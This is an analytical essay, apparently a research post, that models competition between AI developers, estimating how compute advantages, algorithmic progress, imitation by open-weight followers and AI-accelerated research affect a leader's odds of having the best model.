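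Luck in development limits how much a longer series of contests can favor the model with more compute. At an r of 0.34, a model with twice the compute of its rival wins 56% of the questions that only one of the two solves. If both models were exactly as good as their compute predicts, the one with more compute would win a series of 101 such questions 88% of the time. Including luck in development lowers this to 63%, and adding more questions hardly changes it.

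The result is sensitive to the spread in efficiency. The table includes two smaller spreads and the 186-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found on MATH Level 5.

| 90th percentile of efficiency, relative to 10th | Better model with 2x compute | r at 2x compute | Better model with 10x compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 186 times (MATH Level 5) | 59% | 0.55 | 79% |
| 41 times (MMLU-Pro) | 63% | 0.78 | 87% |
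| 10 times | 71% | 1.3 | 97% |
| 3 times | 87% | 2.8 | over 99.9% |

Frontier models probably vary less in compute efficiency than the models in this regression. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some of the 41-fold spread comes from specialisation and fine-tuning. A model tuned for programming may do badly on an academic test even if its developer used compute efficiently. Errors in the compute figures also look like differences in efficiency. A developer about to start its largest training run can also try its methods on smaller models first, then stop or adjust the run if it goes badly.

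Persistent differences between the leading developers also seem much smaller than 41-fold. In the full regression, the estimated efficiencies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are within a factor of about 2.2 of one another, although the margins of error for three of the four are very wide. If a 10-fold spread is more accurate for companies like these, r is about 1.3, roughly the exponent for Hex.

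The slope still matters indirectly, because Mertens and colleagues divided the unexplained differences in scores by the slope to convert them into compute. If the true slope were twice as steep, the 41-fold spread would shrink to 6.4-fold and r would rise to about 1.6. Anything that flattens the measured slope, such as random errors in compute figures, makes development look more random than it is.

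A wide spread also changes how a developer should use its compute. With twice its rival's budget, it could train two models of the rival's size and release the better one. The three models would be independent draws, each equally likely to be the best, so the developer would win two thirds of the time, slightly more than the 63% from one larger run. With a 10-fold spread, the larger run is better, winning 71% of the time. The two-thirds figure assumes the developer can tell which of its two models is better.

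### Compute and better methods

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Mertens and colleagues, by contrast, attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

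The two claims conflict less than they appear to, since they cover different periods and different kinds of model. Mertens and colleagues use data that end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which developers train with large amounts of reinforcement learning. When they added ten reasoning models, compute remained the largest factor in frontier progress, but by a smaller margin.

Kaplan's figures show how much those later stages of training can add. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A curve of pretraining loss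 against compute would not show these gains. Not all of them come from better methods, though, because reinforcement learning also uses compute.

The share of progress due to compute also depends on how fast compute grew. Between the two top models that Mertens and colleagues compare, compute grew nearly 5,000-fold and added 2.9 to the log-odds of a correct answer. If it had grown only tenfold, it would have added 0.8, about as much as the 0.7 from improvements that all developers shared. A company that holds its training compute below 10^26 operations while its models keep improving will find that most of the gain comes from better methods.

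However, part of the disagreement may be real. Kaplan writes that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Mertens and colleagues relied on such estimates for several closed models, including one of about 4 × 10^27 operations for GPT-4.5, which is at least 40 times what most of the 2026 Claude models used. If outsiders overestimate compute mainly for the best models, the regression credits compute with gains that came from methods. Leaving out the doubtful estimates can't settle this, because it also removes many of the closed models that Kaplan's claim is about.

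Kaplan's claim is also weaker than it may sound, because it covers only most models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that Anthropic's largest models may well have exceeded 10^26 operations.

Both claims divide up the credit for progress over time, whereas r describes rivals at a given date, so neither is an estimate of r. In a ratio-form contest, better methods affect the odds only when one developer has them and another doesn't. A developer with half its rival's compute and methods three times as efficient has 1.5 times the rival's effective compute and becomes the favourite. A forecast based only on compute would wrongly make the rival the favourite, even with the correct value of r.

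Better methods may themselves depend on compute, because researchers need it to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With equal labour, a developer with twice the research compute improves its methods 37% faster. Kaplan says that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research. Compute could therefore be decisive even if most progress came from methods, as long as the developer with more compute found those methods first. We would then need to compare developers' total compute rather than the compute behind one model.

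The largest developers may also benefit more from the same discovery. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes methods that help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, a technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by 4 at 10^25. Over that range, a tenfold increase in actual compute raises effective compute 13-fold on average, so r would be about 11% higher than if the technique helped every model equally.

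### Rivals who follow

A developer can also close a gap by copying a rival, which it can do by reading the rival's published research, hiring its staff or training on the outputs of its models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, roughly indicate how far followers trail, because most of the best ones come from developers with less compute than the leaders.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap is larger for hacking and other cybersecurity tasks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts the leading open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai,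 six to seven months behind. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of tasks that models can complete.

To turn a lag into odds, we can ask how much effective compute grows during it. If effective compute doubles every 4.2 months, as in the example of first arrival, then

effective-compute ratio = 2^(lag in months / 4.2)

and the leader's odds are this ratio raised to the power r. The table uses three measured exponents: 0.34 for MMLU-Pro, 0.55 for Connect Four and Pentago, and 1.25 for Hex.

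| Follower | Lag | Effective-compute ratio | Leader's odds at r = 0.34 | At r = 0.55 | At r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 93 days | 1.6 | 1.2:1 (54%) | 1.3:1 (57%) | 1.9:1 (65%) |
| Open models, length of tasks | 4.4 months | 2.1 | 1.3:1 (56%) | 1.5:1 (60%) | 2.5:1 (71%) |
| Amazon Ergo, general index | 177 days | 2.6 | 1.4:1 (58%) | 1.7:1 (63%) | 3.3:1 (77%) |
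| GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6.5 months | 2.9 | 1.4:1 (59%) | 1.8:1 (64%) | 3.8:1 (79%) |

These odds are probably too low. The estimate of how fast methods improve predates reasoning models, and the gap looks larger when measured in capability. Mozilla cites Epoch AI's finding that open models trail by an average of eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about four months. For Llama models, a tenfold increase in compute added roughly 9 to 11 points, so eight points would take five to eight times the compute. Four months of growth at the rate used in the table gives the leader only 1.9 times the compute. At r = 0.55, the larger compute gap would raise the leader's odds from 1.4:1 to between 2.5:1 and 3.1:1.

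The lags may also be too short because, as Raschka notes, closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released. But the lag depends on when someone measures it, since it grows each day until the next open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out.

By either conversion, the leading Chinese model trails by less than the difference in national resources would suggest. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one. Kimi's lag of 93 days corresponds to an effective-compute ratio of 1.6 by the first method and about 4 by the second.

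Imitation would explain this. Suppose a follower recovers a share λ of the leader's advantage, measured on a logarithmic scale. The effective-compute ratio is then (C1/C2)^(1 − λ), and the exponent falls from r to (1 − λ)r. If the leading American and Chinese developers also differed sevenfold in compute, λ would be about 0.75 by the first method and 0.3 by the second. But national totals are a poor guide to any one developer's compute. Several American companies share their country's chips and use many of them to serve customers rather than train models. Chinese developers may also have found more efficient methods independently, which would not be imitation.

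Imitation is easiest when the level of skill to match is fixed. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers over about two years. A contest to offer a fixed level of skill at a low price therefore depends much less on compute than a contest to have the best model. Mozilla reports that open and closed models can both handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours, and that the four-month lag appears in tasks that take eight to 12 hours.

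A developer that only copies the leader can narrow the gap but can't overtake. In the table, a rival three months behind has a 35% to 46% chance of winning a single comparison. But if the prize goes to the first developer to reach some capability, that rival has no chance while it relies on copying the leader. Imitation then affects how long the winner has the capability to itself, and a three-month monopoly may be worth far less than a permanent one.

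### When a lead speeds up research

The exponents so far are based on a fixed gap between developers. If AI systems help with AI research, a developer with better systems may improve them faster, and a small lead can grow.

The best evidence comes from the evaluation group METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

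The uncertainty is larger than the interval suggests. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

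Faster progress widens the capability gap between two developers even if both speed up equally. Suppose one developer follows the other's path three months later. The lag stays at three months, but the capability gap is whatever the leader gained during those months. If both developers progress twice as fast, that gap doubles. Because the gap is logarithmic in compute, doubling it squares the compute ratio, so Kimi's 1.6 would become 2.7. At r = 1.25, the leader's odds would rise from 1.9:1 to 3.5:1.

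A lead in research compute adds to this. Suppose one developer has twice its rival's compute for both training and research, and the two have equal labour. In the model Tadepalli uses, if the rival's methods double in efficiency every eight months, the leader's improve 37% faster. The leader's effective-compute ratio grows from 2 to 2.9 after one year and 4.3 after two. With r = 0.55, its odds rise from 1.5:1 to 2.2:1 over the two years. Measured against the original twofold lead in compute, the exponent rises from 0.55 to 1.15.

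That calculation leaves out any help AI gives developers in improving their methods. If such help made both developers' methods improve twice as fast, the ratio would reach 4.3 after one year instead of two. If the leader's better models also gave it more help than its rival got, the gap would grow even faster. Imitation limits the gap, because a follower that copies each new method within a few months never falls two years behind in methods.

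Some of what METR measured may be a rival catching up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best scores on its index to April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this acceleration was mostly at OpenAI, and that Anthropic had a similar one in late 2025. If both came from large-scale reinforcement learning, Anthropic's faster progress was the delayed benefit of a method OpenAI already had. That progress would then be weak evidence about feedback, and the acceleration would not repeat.

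METR's view is partly compatible with this, since it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Tadepalli offers another reason to lower the 80% figure. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and counting that compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. This matters in a race because a rival can copy a method or use a similar AI assistant more easily than it can acquire as many chips.

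How far feedback could go is even less certain. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), progress sustains itself without further growth in compute or human labour in 49% of simulations. The largest source of uncertainty is how quickly AI systems become cheaper to run for research they can already do.

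If progress became self-sustaining, an exponent measured between two models would badly understate the value of being ahead when that began. A three-month lead might then grow into a gap of more than several years of progress at the old rate. The exponent would still help determine which developer had that lead.
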